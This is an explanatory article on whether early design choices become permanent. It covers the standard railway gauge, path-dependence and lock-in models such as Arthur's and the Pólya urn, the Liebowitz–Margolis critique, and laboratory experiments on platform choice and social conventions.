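# Whether the first developers' design choices for a technology become permanent

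## What it means for an early design choice to become permanent

More than half of the world's railway routes, including some that carry trains at 300 kilometres an hour, use standard gauge, which means the rails are 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm) apart. That spacing comes, to within half an inch, from a small group of horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, in the north of England, where the engineer George Stephenson experimented with steam locomotives in the 1810s. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, Stephenson kept the tramways' gauge when he moved on to modern railways, without recalculating the best width. His Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, then became the model for many of the first lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America.

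The first developers of a technology, such as Stephenson for the railway, are the people or organisations that build its first working or first widely used version. They decide many details that later users inherit. Some of these details last for centuries and others disappear within a few years. A few organisations are now deciding how the first widely used AI systems work and behave, and it is uncertain which of those decisions will last.

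### How a gauge outlasts the track

A design choice is a decision about how a technology works that its makers could have made differently. The railway gauge qualifies because competent people wanted a different one. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches because they regarded a steam railway as a new engineering problem, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001). Stephenson kept the tramways' 4 feet 8 inches and added half an inch to give the wheel flanges more room. His son Robert, also a railway engineer, later conceded to a parliamentary commission that he would find it difficult to give a good reason for so odd a measure, according to The Spectator's *Extracts from the Evidence of Witnesses* (1846). He and his father had been free to pick another width when they advised on the first Belgian railways. But changing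 it by an inch or two would have meant building engines to a new pattern, so he kept the old width.

The standard railway gauge is 4 feet 8.5 inches because of where one engineer happened to work before 1820, not because of anything about modern locomotives or traffic. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. The economist Paul David gave the idea its first wide audience with his account of the typewriter keyboard, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He described a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance events, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

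Later engineers kept the gauge for reasons that had little to do with George Stephenson's. Robert Stephenson told the commission that the railways around Leeds adopted it because they had to connect to the Liverpool and Manchester line to reach the port of Liverpool. Each new line on the gauge made it more useful to the next. This is a network effect, in which a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

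Changing gauge also cost money. Two lines running out of London had started with a gauge of 5 feet, and Robert Stephenson converted them when their owners saw that they would have to connect with the Midlands. The work covered 88 miles, took about six weeks and cost £52,000, or roughly £590 a mile, much of it for new wheels and altered engines. That sum is a switching cost, meaning the money, time or retraining a user needs to change technology.

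Switching costs grow with the installed base, the equipment, software and skills already built around a technology. By 1845, when the Liverpool and Manchester line was fifteen years old, a speaker in the House of Commons was already arguing that the narrower gauge had spread too far for Parliament to interfere with it. Widening it, he said in a speech that Hansard records, would mean altering tunnels, viaducts, embankments and, hardest of all, bridges. (The London lines had it easier. They were narrowing their track, and a narrower train still fits through the old tunnel.)

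None of the original track or rolling stock is still in service, but railways still use the original gauge. Puffert explains this by the need for wheels to fit the rails. Track and rolling stock wear out at different times, and whichever a railway replaces first has to match what remains, so the gauge can outlast all the original equipment.

Where these forces are strong enough, the result is lock-in, a state in which users keep a technology because changing it would cost each of them more than they would gain. The gains arrive over many years, so *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online note, compares the switching cost with their discounted present value. The definition considers each user separately because a railway that converts alone loses its connections to its neighbours, even if all of them would be better off converting together. Some economists reserve "lock-in" for cases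 in which users are stuck with an inferior technology, but the definition here leaves quality open because it is a separate and often disputed question.

### Four questions that people run together

A claim that some early choice "became permanent" may concern any of four things:

- whether the first firm survives;
- whether its design survives;
- whether the design is worse than an available alternative;
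- whether the choice was contingent, meaning that other competent developers in the same position might well have made it differently.

A design and the firm that developed it can easily have different fates. Sony is still in business, but it withdrew its Betamax video format after JVC's rival VHS won the market. The QWERTY keyboard, by contrast, long outlived the early typewriter its inventors designed it for. No one owned the railway gauge, so its originators earned no royalties as it spread.

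Whether a surviving design is worse than the alternatives depends on which alternatives count as available. Puffert reports that most railway engineers now think a somewhat broader gauge would suit most purposes better. They would choose it if they were building from scratch, but they think the gain is too small to justify the cost of converting existing railways. Opinions can also change over time. Robert Stephenson once wanted three or four more inches to make room for the machinery of more powerful engines, but by the time he gave evidence, he thought better arrangements of the mechanism had made the extra width unnecessary.

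David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, distinguishes path-dependent processes in general from the subset in which markets may also fail to reach an efficient result. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, that a process is liable to inefficiency simply because it depends on its past. David (2007), in *Path dependence*, uses the term "QWERTY-effects" for the bad cases, in which markets settle on one outcome when a different one would have left someone better off and no one worse off. Proving that the standard railway gauge is perfectly good would therefore not refute the claim that history selected it.

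Contingency gets the least attention of the four, and it decides how much influence the first developer really had. The philosophers MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to measure it. Let *T* be how long some feature of the world lasts, given that a certain event took place, and let Δ*T* be the part of that duration which is due to the event. Then

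contingency = Δ*T* / *T*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the standard gauge lasts 200 years. If it would never have come into use without Stephenson, all 200 years are due to him and contingency is 1. If another engineer would have introduced it five years later, with the same end date, only five years are due to him and contingency is 0.025. If it would have lasted just as long without him, contingency is 0. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Stephenson, so in practice one has to use expected durations. If there is a 30% chance that someone else would have established the same gauge for the same 200 years, and a 70% chance that it would never have appeared, its expected duration without Stephenson is 60 years and contingency is (200 − 60) / 200, or 0.7.

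In the framework, the difference an event makes is the product of significance (the average value the feature adds per unit of time), persistence (*T*) and contingency. If any competent developer would have made the same choice, contingency is zero, so the first developer has no special influence even if the choice lasts for a thousand years. MacAskill and colleagues also sketch a second version, which measures contingency as a share of the feature's value instead of its duration. The two versions agree when the feature adds a fixed amount of value each year.

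There is good evidence that the gauge was contingent. The rival bidders had proposed a different gauge, and the mining districts of the late eighteenth century used so many gauges that a Stephenson who had learned his trade at another colliery would probably have used a different one. Puffert concludes that the Liverpool and Manchester gauge would in either case "almost surely have been different". However, the degree of contingency depends on how finely one describes the choice. The main British proposals of the 1820s and 1830s lay between 4 feet 8 inches and 7 feet. Stephenson determined the exact gauge, but he had little influence over whether railways would have two rails a few feet apart. If the engineers are right that the inefficiency is small, the exact gauge has had only a modest effect on how well trains run, so its significance is low even though its persistence and contingency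 are high.

### Four fates of an early choice

People often keep an old design and build something on top of it, so for most technologies it is too coarse to ask only whether the design lasted. A scale of four outcomes, with examples from the gauges, describes what happens more fully.

| Fate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Still in use as made | Stephenson's 4 ft 8.5 in |
| Worked around | Still in use beneath an added layer | The 7 ft gauge of Britain's Great Western Railway, on main routes where the company ran three-rail track that could carry trains of both widths |
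| Replaced | Given up after wide use | The 1,600 mm gauge of the German state of Baden, which converted in 1854–55 |
| Never dominant | Never widely used | 5 ft 6 in in Britain, where a few short lines took it and soon converted |

How a design choice is classified depends on the place and date. Baden's railway gauge was the standard in Baden, so it counts as replaced there, but it was never dominant across Europe. The Great Western Railway's broad gauge was worked around for decades before a conversion that ended in 1892, so it would be correct to classify it as worked around in 1880 and as replaced in 1900.

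Working around an early choice creates its own problems, so it is important to distinguish this from simply keeping the choice. Robert Stephenson considered adding a third rail for the last three and a half miles into London before he converted the two 5-foot lines. He dropped the idea because he could find no way to operate both gauges inside the terminus at Shoreditch, and because the company would have needed two separate fleets of carriages.

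### Why long-lasting is not permanent

Suppose that a standard has a 1% chance of replacement every year, and that the chance never changes. It survives one year with probability 0.99, two years with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and *n* years with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. For 100 years this comes to 37%. For 1,000 years it comes to about 0.004%, or one chance in 23,000. A standard of this kind would probably outlive everyone who was alive at its adoption and would almost certainly be gone within a millennium. Other yearly rates give very different pictures:

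| Yearly chance of replacement | Survives 100 years | Survives 150 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 5% | about 2 in a billion |
| 1% | 37% | 22% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 86% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 98.5% | 90% |

The distinction has an exact counterpart in the mathematics David uses to define path dependence. Some random processes can always get from any state to any other, directly or by stages, and in the long run their early steps stop affecting the outcome. Others contain two or more absorbing states, or groups of states, that the process cannot leave once it enters, and the early steps determine where it ends up. Strict permanence would require an absorbing state. A standard with even a small fixed chance of replacement each year is not in one, however secure it looks to its users.

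If a standard has survived for 150 years, as several of the best-known examples have, we can infer mainly that its yearly chance of replacement was not high. At 2% a year, only one standard in twenty lasts that long, so rates above 2% are hard to believe. But we can tell very little from its survival about how low the rate is. A standard with a yearly rate of 0.1% has an 86% chance of surviving 150 years, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 98.5% chance, so a survivor could easily be either. Over the next thousand years, the first has a 37% chance of surviving and the second has a 90% chance.

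Forecasting how long the standard will last requires an assumption about its yearly probability of ending. An observer might start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the standard has survived 150 years, Bayes' rule would then give a 50% chance that it lasts another 151 years and a 13% chance that it lasts another 1,000. An observer who initially gave more weight to very low values would get higher figures from the same 150 years.

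The constant rate is a simplification, because the chance of replacement falls as the installed base grows and can rise abruptly when a new technology appears. The new technology need not be a better version of the old one. Puffert notes that many of the narrow-gauge light railways that once took farm produce to market in Europe disappeared because road transport took over their work.

All of this assumes that the observer picked the standard without knowing how it would turn out, which is never true of famous cases. If 1,000 standards start in the same year and each has a 2% yearly chance of replacement, about 48 remain after 150 years. A historian looking for examples of early choices will find those 48 in daily use but will have to search archives for the other 952. The survivors will look remarkably durable, although nothing set them apart at the start. This is selection bias, in which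 a sample misleads about the whole group because people noticed its members as a result of the outcome being studied.

Looking only at the choices that survived can make early choices seem more permanent than they are. Puffert finds that wherever a region with several railway gauges has settled on one, the winner was one of the earliest. But North America had six gauges in widespread use by the 1870s, and only one of them remains, apart from a few tourist lines. A history of the standard gauge can explain how a choice survives, but estimating the share of early choices that survive requires a list that includes the failures.

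## Economic models of how an early lead becomes fixed

Economists have also studied the question with models instead of a list of survivors. In these models, adopters arrive one after another, each following a rule for choosing between two technologies, and the economist calculates where the market ends up. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents the best-known model of this kind. Arthur writes in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals had rejected the paper over six years, when the subject seemed rare and esoteric.

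### How a lead of 21 settles the market

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each adopter picks one of them when their old equipment wears out, and then keeps it. Half the adopters have a taste for A and half have a taste for B, and they arrive in random order. In the numerical version that Puffert reprints, each technology becomes more valuable by 0.1 for every earlier adopter:

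| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters who prefer A | 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A) | 8 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B) |
| Adopters who prefer B | 8 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A) | 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B) |

Each person gets 10 from their favourite technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. The first person to arrive therefore follows their taste. If A has 50 adopters and B has 35, a newcomer who prefers B would get 13 from A and 13.5 from B, and chooses B. If A has 60 adopters and B has 35, the same newcomer would get 14 from A and 13.5 from B, and chooses A. A lead of 20 exactly cancels the effect of taste. Assuming that people follow their taste when the payoffs are equal, everyone chooses the leader once the lead reaches 21. Each new adopter then lengthens the lead, so nobody picks the other technology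 again.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on computer simulation, treats A's lead over B as a random walk, like a series of coin flips. The lead goes up one step when someone who prefers A arrives and down one step when someone who prefers B arrives, until it reaches +21 or −21. These barriers are absorbing states, meaning the walk cannot leave them, which is the condition for strict permanence.

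The average length of the walk can be calculated from the square of the lead. If the lead is 5, the next arrival takes it to 6 or 4, so its square goes from 25 to 36 or 16, an average of 26. The square grows by an average of 1 per arrival, whatever the lead. It starts at 0 and equals 441 when the walk stops, so lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average. About half of all runs finish within 330 adoptions, but one in twenty takes more than about 1,150.

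If A wins after exactly 441 adoptions, it has 231 adopters, or 52.4% of the market, and B has 210. The market shares would still look close, although the result could no longer change.

A head start is valuable in this model. Suppose the developer of A signs up ten customers before B goes on sale. Because up and down steps are equally likely, the average lead stays at 10 for the whole walk. If A wins with probability *p*, the walk ends at +21 with probability *p* and at −21 with probability 1 − *p*, so

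21*p* − 21(1 − *p*) = 10,

which gives *p* = 31/42, or 74%. By the same calculation, a lead of one customer gives A a 52% chance and a lead of 20 gives it a 98% chance.

These results depend on how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. If each one adds only 0.05, a technology needs a lead of 41 to override people's tastes, and lock-in takes an average of 1,681 adoptions, nearly four times as long. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, Arthur also works out what happens without increasing returns. If earlier adoptions don't affect the payoffs, everyone follows their taste and the market splits evenly. If they reduce the payoffs, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites, adopters turn to whichever technology is behind, and the market again splits evenly. Even with increasing returns, both technologies can survive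 if the benefit of further adoption eventually levels off.

Subsidies become less effective as the lead grows. When A is 100 adopters ahead, a newcomer who prefers B would get 8 more from A, so only a payment of more than 8 would change their mind. Each further adoption of A raises the required payment by 0.1.

Every run of the model starts with no adopters on either side, and only the order of arrivals differs. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the political scientist Scott Page therefore distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, in which a small difference at the start leads to a large difference later.

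### How adopters can all choose the worse technology

In the first model neither technology is better for everyone, so lock-in disappoints half the adopters whichever side wins. Arthur used a second table to show that the market can also settle on a technology that pays everybody less. All adopters now have the same taste. A pays 10 + 0.1*n* and B pays 4 + 0.3*n*, where *n* is the number of earlier adopters of that technology:

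| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| B pays | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, and picks A. The second would get 10.1 from A or 4 from B, and also picks A. B never gets its first adopter, so it never improves, and the gap widens with every choice. Yet with more than 30 adopters, B would offer the next one a higher payoff than A would with the same number. A hundred people who all choose A receive 1,495 in total, but they would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

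The crossover at 30 makes B look better than it is, because the first 30 adopters of B would have received less than they would have from A. If each person's payoff is fixed on the day they adopt, the total payoffs from A and B become equal only at 61 adopters, so A is the better choice for a market of 50 people.

Chance plays no part in this result, because all adopters are alike and the order in which they arrive cannot matter. A wins every time because each adopter considers only their own payoff and ignores how their choice could benefit later adopters. The early adopters have no reason to accept a lower payoff for someone else's benefit, so choosing A is not a mistake on their part.

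### Why early draws count most

In Arthur's first model, people respond to the size of the lead, but in a wider family of models they respond to market share. The simplest of these is the Pólya urn, which starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball drawn is black, the urn then has two black balls and one white, so the chance of drawing black again is two in three.

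The share of black balls eventually settles at a value, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. After any number of draws, every possible split between the added black and white balls is equally likely.

Early draws have the largest effect because the urn holds few balls. The first black draw raises the black share from 50% to 67%. When the urn has 51 balls of each colour, one more black ball raises the share only from 50% to 50.5%. In this urn the current share is also the best forecast of the final share, so each draw changes the expected final share by the same amount. Neither colour ever takes over the urn completely, so early events can permanently influence a market even if it never locks in to a single product.

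In the general version, the chance of adding a black ball can be any function of the current black share. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the mathematics, which three groups of researchers, including Arthur's, discovered independently in the early 1980s. The black share can settle only at a value where the chance of adding a black ball equals the share itself. It stays there if small departures shrink, and moves away if they grow.

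In Franchini's simplified example of Arthur's theory, each new customer asks three earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. If 60% of earlier customers have product A, the chance that at least two of the three have it is 64.8%, which is higher than A's current share, so that share tends to rise. At an even split, neither product's share tends to rise, but any departure from it grows, and in the long run one product takes the whole market. The average change in A's share with each purchase is the chance that the new customer buys A minus A's current share, divided by the number of customers, including the new one. With ten earlier customers, a share of 60% rises on average by about 0.4 percentage points at the next purchase. With a thousand, it rises by about 0.005 points.

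The side that wins therefore depends mostly on what happens while the market is small. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, describe the same pattern for a wide class of such urns, in which early random fluctuations select one of several possible long-run outcomes. (Experimenters have since estimated urn functions from the choices of real groups.)

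### Why existing users stay

The adopters in Arthur's model choose once and never reconsider. Real users can switch, but Paul David's early articles identified three conditions that together discourage switching. Puffert lists these as technical interrelatedness (the parts of a system have to fit each other), increasing returns to the use of a common technique, and investment in equipment or skills that is hard to reverse.

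Durable equipment alone would keep a design in use only until the equipment wore out. The railway gauge has lasted much longer because it met all three conditions. David chose the typewriter as his example because the keyboard and the typist's training have to fit each other. Economists dispute how much the layout disadvantages its users.

### The case that foresight and ownership prevent bad outcomes

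The most influential criticism came in 1995 from Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They asked what the adopters in Arthur's table of A and B know. If each payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt, and everyone knows there will be more than 30 adopters, then it makes sense for all of them to choose B from the start. No adopter could do better by switching to A alone.

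The same is true of A, which weakens this argument. If a hundred people are going to choose A, each gets about 20, and anyone who chose B alone would get about 4. So even an adopter who knows the whole table has to guess what the others will do. Arthur's 1989 paper finds that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in more likely.

Liebowitz and Margolis have a better argument about ownership. If payoffs depend on the number of earlier adopters, everyone would like to go last, so someone has to give the first adopters a reason to begin. Liebowitz and Margolis compare A and B to two cities where firms benefit from being near other firms. A landowner can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the money through higher rents from later arrivals. The owner of a patented technology can likewise sell below cost at first and raise the price later.

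In Arthur's table, subsidizing early customers is surprisingly cheap. Suppose a firm owns B and nobody owns A. B's first customer would get 10 from A and only 4 from B, so the firm has to offer slightly more than 6. The second customer needs 5.7, the third 5.4, and the twentieth 0.3, for a total of 63. After that, B is worth at least 10 without a subsidy, so the firm can start charging for it. It recovers its 63 by the 41st customer and could collect up to 948 from the first hundred.

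If A also has an owner, both firms can subsidise their early customers. But a hundred adopters create 1,885 of value with B and 1,495 with A, so the owner of B can afford to offer more. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 and 1,450, which makes the gap larger but does not change the order.)

By the same arithmetic, this remedy also appears to have two limits. First, it has to come early. If a hundred people have already adopted A, the first customer for B needs a subsidy of 16 instead of 6, and the subsidies have to continue through the 54th customer. The total cost is about 435, even if nobody else joins A in the meantime. Second, an owner does not always steer people towards the better technology. If only 50 customers will ever arrive, the owner of B still makes a profit against an unowned rival, although the 50 would have created more value with A.

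Some design choices also have no owner. Nobody could charge for the use of a railway gauge, so nobody could have recovered the money spent subsidizing a better one.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that economists were using "path dependence" for three different situations:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
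- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- In third-degree path dependence, the choice is worse and the error is remediable, meaning that people could have recognised and achieved something better, then or later, and did not.

A's victory in the second table is a second-degree case if nobody knew how much B would improve, and a third-degree case if somebody knew and had a workable way to bring people to B. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a challenge to standard economics. They think it must be rare, because it requires someone who knows that B is better but cannot find a way to profit from that knowledge, as well as adopters who know little beyond their own immediate payoff.

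Puffert replies that the people involved usually lack the foresight. The cases that interest historians mostly concern new products in untested markets, where nobody knows the payoffs in the later columns of the table. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in a foreword to Arthur's collected articles that the model applies when people form expectations from limited information. David had argued in 1987 that lock-in can come too quickly, before anyone has learned the payoffs of the different paths. Both sides could agree to call such cases second-degree, but they disagree about whether these cases are important.

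The second degree of path dependence matters as much as the third for how long a design lasts, because users who are stuck with A stay with it for the same reasons whether or not someone could have warned the first adopter. Puffert also points out that the scheme ignores who wins and who loses. If two firms offer equally good designs, society loses nothing whichever one prevails, but only one firm gets the profits.

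A further problem is that third-degree cases are rare partly by definition. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising users among the costs of changing. If everyone would prefer B but bringing them together would cost more than they would gain, the outcome is not remediable and so does not count as third-degree. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a government should intervene, but almost anything that keeps a bad standard in place can be counted as a cost of removing it. According to Puffert, David went further and argued that the concept becomes incoherent on close examination. David himself wrote that he was first drawn to path dependence because he wanted economics to take account of history, not because of inefficiency.

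### Models in which the early choice wears off

In all of these models an early lead can become permanent in the strict sense. Two papers from 1993 reached a different conclusion by letting people choose repeatedly and assuming that they usually make the best response but have a small chance of deviating, through error or experiment. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, members of a fixed group respond to what the group is currently doing. In Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, people respond to a sample of recent choices. In both models, when two conventions compete and deviations are very rare, the group spends almost all of its time, over a long enough period, following the same convention regardless of where it started.

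In an example with ten players, each player chooses A or B in every round. A gives a payoff of 1 for each player who used it in the previous round, and B gives 2 for each. If three players used B last time, B gives 6 and A gives 7, so the best response is A. If four players used B, B gives 8 and A gives 6, so the best response is B. The players normally choose the best response, but each has a 1% chance per round of doing the opposite.

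Suppose that everyone begins with A. One or two deviations have no effect, because in the next round the best response is still A. The group moves to B only if at least four of the ten deviate in the same round. The chance of exactly four is

210 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁶,

where 210 is the number of ways to pick four players out of ten. Including the much smaller chances of five or more, this comes to about one in 500,000 per round. Once the group has moved to B, it returns to A only if at least seven players deviate together, which has a chance of about one in 860 billion. In the long run the group therefore uses A as its convention for less than one round in a million, even if it started there.

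The effect of the early choice wears off, but slowly. If the players choose once a day, they take about 1,370 years on average to leave A. It takes this long because four deviations have to happen in the same round, rather than in four different rounds.

The average wait also depends heavily on the chance of deviating and the number of players. If each player deviates 10% of the time instead of 1%, the group leaves A after an average of 78 rounds. With a hundred players and a 1% chance of deviating, at least 34 have to deviate at once for the group to leave A, and the average wait is about 3 × 10⁴¹ rounds. In a large population, a convention can therefore be permanent in practice even though its expected lifetime is finite.

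The convention that pays best doesn't always win in the long run either. Suppose the example is changed so that A pays 2 whatever the others do, and B pays 0.3 for each player who used it in the previous round. If all ten use B, each gets 3, but B pays more than A only when at least seven players use it. It therefore takes seven simultaneous deviations to move the group from A to B and only four to move it back, so the group spends nearly all its time with A. The long run favours the convention that is harder to upset, which in this example is A because its payoff doesn't fall when other players deviate.

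### What the models assume

The models lead to different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about the adopters and about who owns the technology.

| Model | Foresight | Ownership | Number of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | People know current payoffs and ignore later adopters | None | Unlimited, each choosing once |
| Pólya urn | None | None | Unlimited, and every ball stays in the urn |
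| Liebowitz and Margolis | Someone knows the later payoffs | Someone can recover an early subsidy | Enough to repay the subsidy |
| Kandori, Mailath and Rob; Young | People respond only to current or recent choices | None | A fixed group that keeps choosing |

In the 1983 version, Arthur explicitly assumes that adopters need working equipment and so cannot wait for a technology to improve. He also assumes that nobody can price or manipulate either technology, which rules out the strategies that Liebowitz and Margolis later described. His assumptions suit a standard that nobody owns and whose future nobody can judge, while theirs suit a market with patents and well-informed investors.

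Whether a lead is permanent depends most directly on how many adopters there are and how often they choose. Suppose that people in Arthur's first model also make the wrong choice 1% of the time. Past adopters never leave, so once A is 21 ahead, its lead grows by nearly one on average with each arrival, and one mistake does not make another more likely. B then has only about a one in 4,000 chance of ever building a winning lead. In the group of ten, such mistakes are certain to undo lock-in eventually, because everyone chooses afresh each round and there is no stock of earlier adoptions to overcome. Most real technologies are somewhere between these cases, because equipment wears out and its owners choose again, but seldom at the same time.

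## Experiments on whether groups stay with a worse early choice

Railways developed only once, so nobody can observe what would have happened if one of Stephenson's rivals had won the Liverpool and Manchester contract. In a laboratory, researchers can start the same market many times, decide in advance which option is worse, and choose how long it is the only one available. By comparing enough groups that differ only in the length of this head start, they can measure its effect.

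### A worse platform with a head start

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, ran what they believed to be the first laboratory test of the claim that a head start can keep a worse technology in place. Eighty participants each played several games in groups of four, making 60 markets in total. Each game lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open in the first five. In each of the last ten, players chose between two platforms.

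Each group had two players of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. A player earned more when players of the other type were on the same platform, and less when a player of their own type was there to compete with them. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reprint the two sets of payoffs. In one of them, a player's payoff after the platform's fee was:

| Other players on the same platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
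|---|---|---|
| Nobody of the other type | 1 | 1 |
| One of the other type and one of the player's own | 4 | 2 |
| One of the other type | 7 | 5 |
| All three | 9 | 7 |
| Both of the other type | 10 | 8 |

When all four players are on the worse platform, each gets 7. Anyone who moves alone gets 1, so in theory the group could stay there for the whole game, even though everyone would get 9 on the better platform.

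In Hossain and Morgan's experiments, players in all 60 markets converged on a single platform, and it was never the worse one. When the better platform charged a higher fee, it gained players more slowly but still had 90% of the market after four periods, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. When the better platform had the head start, some players tried the worse one as it opened, but this lasted only two periods. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck on a worse platform lies mainly "in the minds of theorists".

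The payoffs may explain why the players left the worse platform so easily. A player who moves alone loses 6 for one period but gains an extra 2 in every later period once the others follow, so someone who moves early, with nine periods left, can easily come out ahead. Moving raises a player's expected payoff immediately if each of the other three has more than about a 37% chance of moving too, a figure that follows from Heggedal and Helland's calculations. When Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment, 60–65% of players chose the better platform as soon as they could.

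Heggedal and Helland tested 108 students at a Norwegian business school. The 48 who played with the original payoffs moved almost entirely to the better platform, as earlier players had. The other 60 played with one number changed in each set of payoffs. In the set shown above, a player on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no competitor got 19 instead of 8. Standard theory predicts that this change has no effect, because staying on that platform was already the best choice in that situation. But coordination collapsed, and in markets with these payoffs where the worse platform had opened first, the better platform had less than 30% of the market in the last ten periods.

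This was a failure to coordinate, not lock-in. In the final game, 27% of players with the changed payoffs switched platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% of those with the original payoffs. The groups hardly ever settled on the worse platform.

The head start had an effect in this experiment. With the changed payoffs, the better platform averaged 51% of the market in the final game when it opened first and 24% when the worse one did. With the original payoffs, the averages were 99% and 93%. Each average covers only four or five markets, and the platforms that opened first also differed in price, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Using data from all the games, Heggedal and Helland estimated that a head start for the worse platform made players 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one. The estimate was less certain for the original payoffs.

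Groups get stuck more often in other laboratory games, such as the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but each can catch a hare alone. The hare is worse but safe, whereas a player left alone on the worse platform in the table gets only 1, the same as a player who moves alone. *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (Kellogg Insight, 2012) describes later experiments by Hossain, Morgan and the economist Dylan Minor. Nearly all of the first markets they tested converged on one platform, even when the two platforms were identical. Both platforms survived only when each suited a different type of player strongly enough to outweigh the difference in quality. But Heggedal and Helland point to an exception in the same work. When the worse platform was the less risky choice for someone who could not predict what others would do, the better platform's share stayed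 around 50–60%.

Some old technologies are like the hare in a stag hunt game, because they keep working for their owners whatever anyone else does. The platform experiments probably underestimate how long people would stay with such a technology.

### The same songs in eight separate groups

People can also follow an early choice because they take it as a sign of quality, even when they gain nothing by matching each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight groups and also saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded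 each song. Every song began with zero downloads in each group.

Salganik and colleagues gave no song a head start, so any early lead came from the tastes of whoever arrived first. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among participants who saw no download counts, and could then compare this with its success in each of the eight groups.

Results varied between groups by more than differences in taste could explain. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, while the middling ones varied most in rank. In all eight groups, popular songs led unpopular ones by more than they did among participants who chose independently.

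Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice with different layouts. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who saw the download counts saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. The effect of an early lead therefore depended partly on how the site displayed the songs.

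In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true popularity of songs so that unpopular ones appeared popular to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

These experiments support Arthur's claim that early chance events matter, at least among options of similar quality. They also suggest that chance has a limited effect, because a poor song needed much more than luck to become a hit. However, listeners could download several songs and did not need anyone else to have the same ones, so a group, unlike a railway network, had no need to settle on one winner.

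### How many dissenters can overturn a convention

In the models of repeated choice, a convention changes only when enough people happen to deviate at once, but people who want a change can deviate together on purpose. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues measured how many such people are needed to change a convention.

Researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. Then a few people working for the researchers began using a different name and stuck to it.

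In the five groups where these committed dissenters made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In the five groups where the dissenters made up 25% or more, most of the others adopted the new name. Minorities of 25–27% won over 72% to 100% of the other members. In one pair of groups, a single extra dissenter made the difference between failure and success.

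A minority this small can win because people judge from a limited number of encounters. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 partners and chose the name most of them had used. The chance that at least seven of someone's last 12 partners used the new name is about one in 1,500 if 15% of the group uses it, and about one in 70 if 25% does. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else.

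Centola and colleagues do not regard 25% as a universal threshold. Their model gives higher values when people remember more encounters, although the threshold stays well below 50% even with memories of more than 100. The experiment also left out the hardest part of organising a change, because its dissenters had instructions to persist. Real dissenters would lose money in most of their encounters until the others switched. The experiment measured how stable a convention is, but it could not test whether groups leave bad conventions more readily than good ones, because neither name was better.

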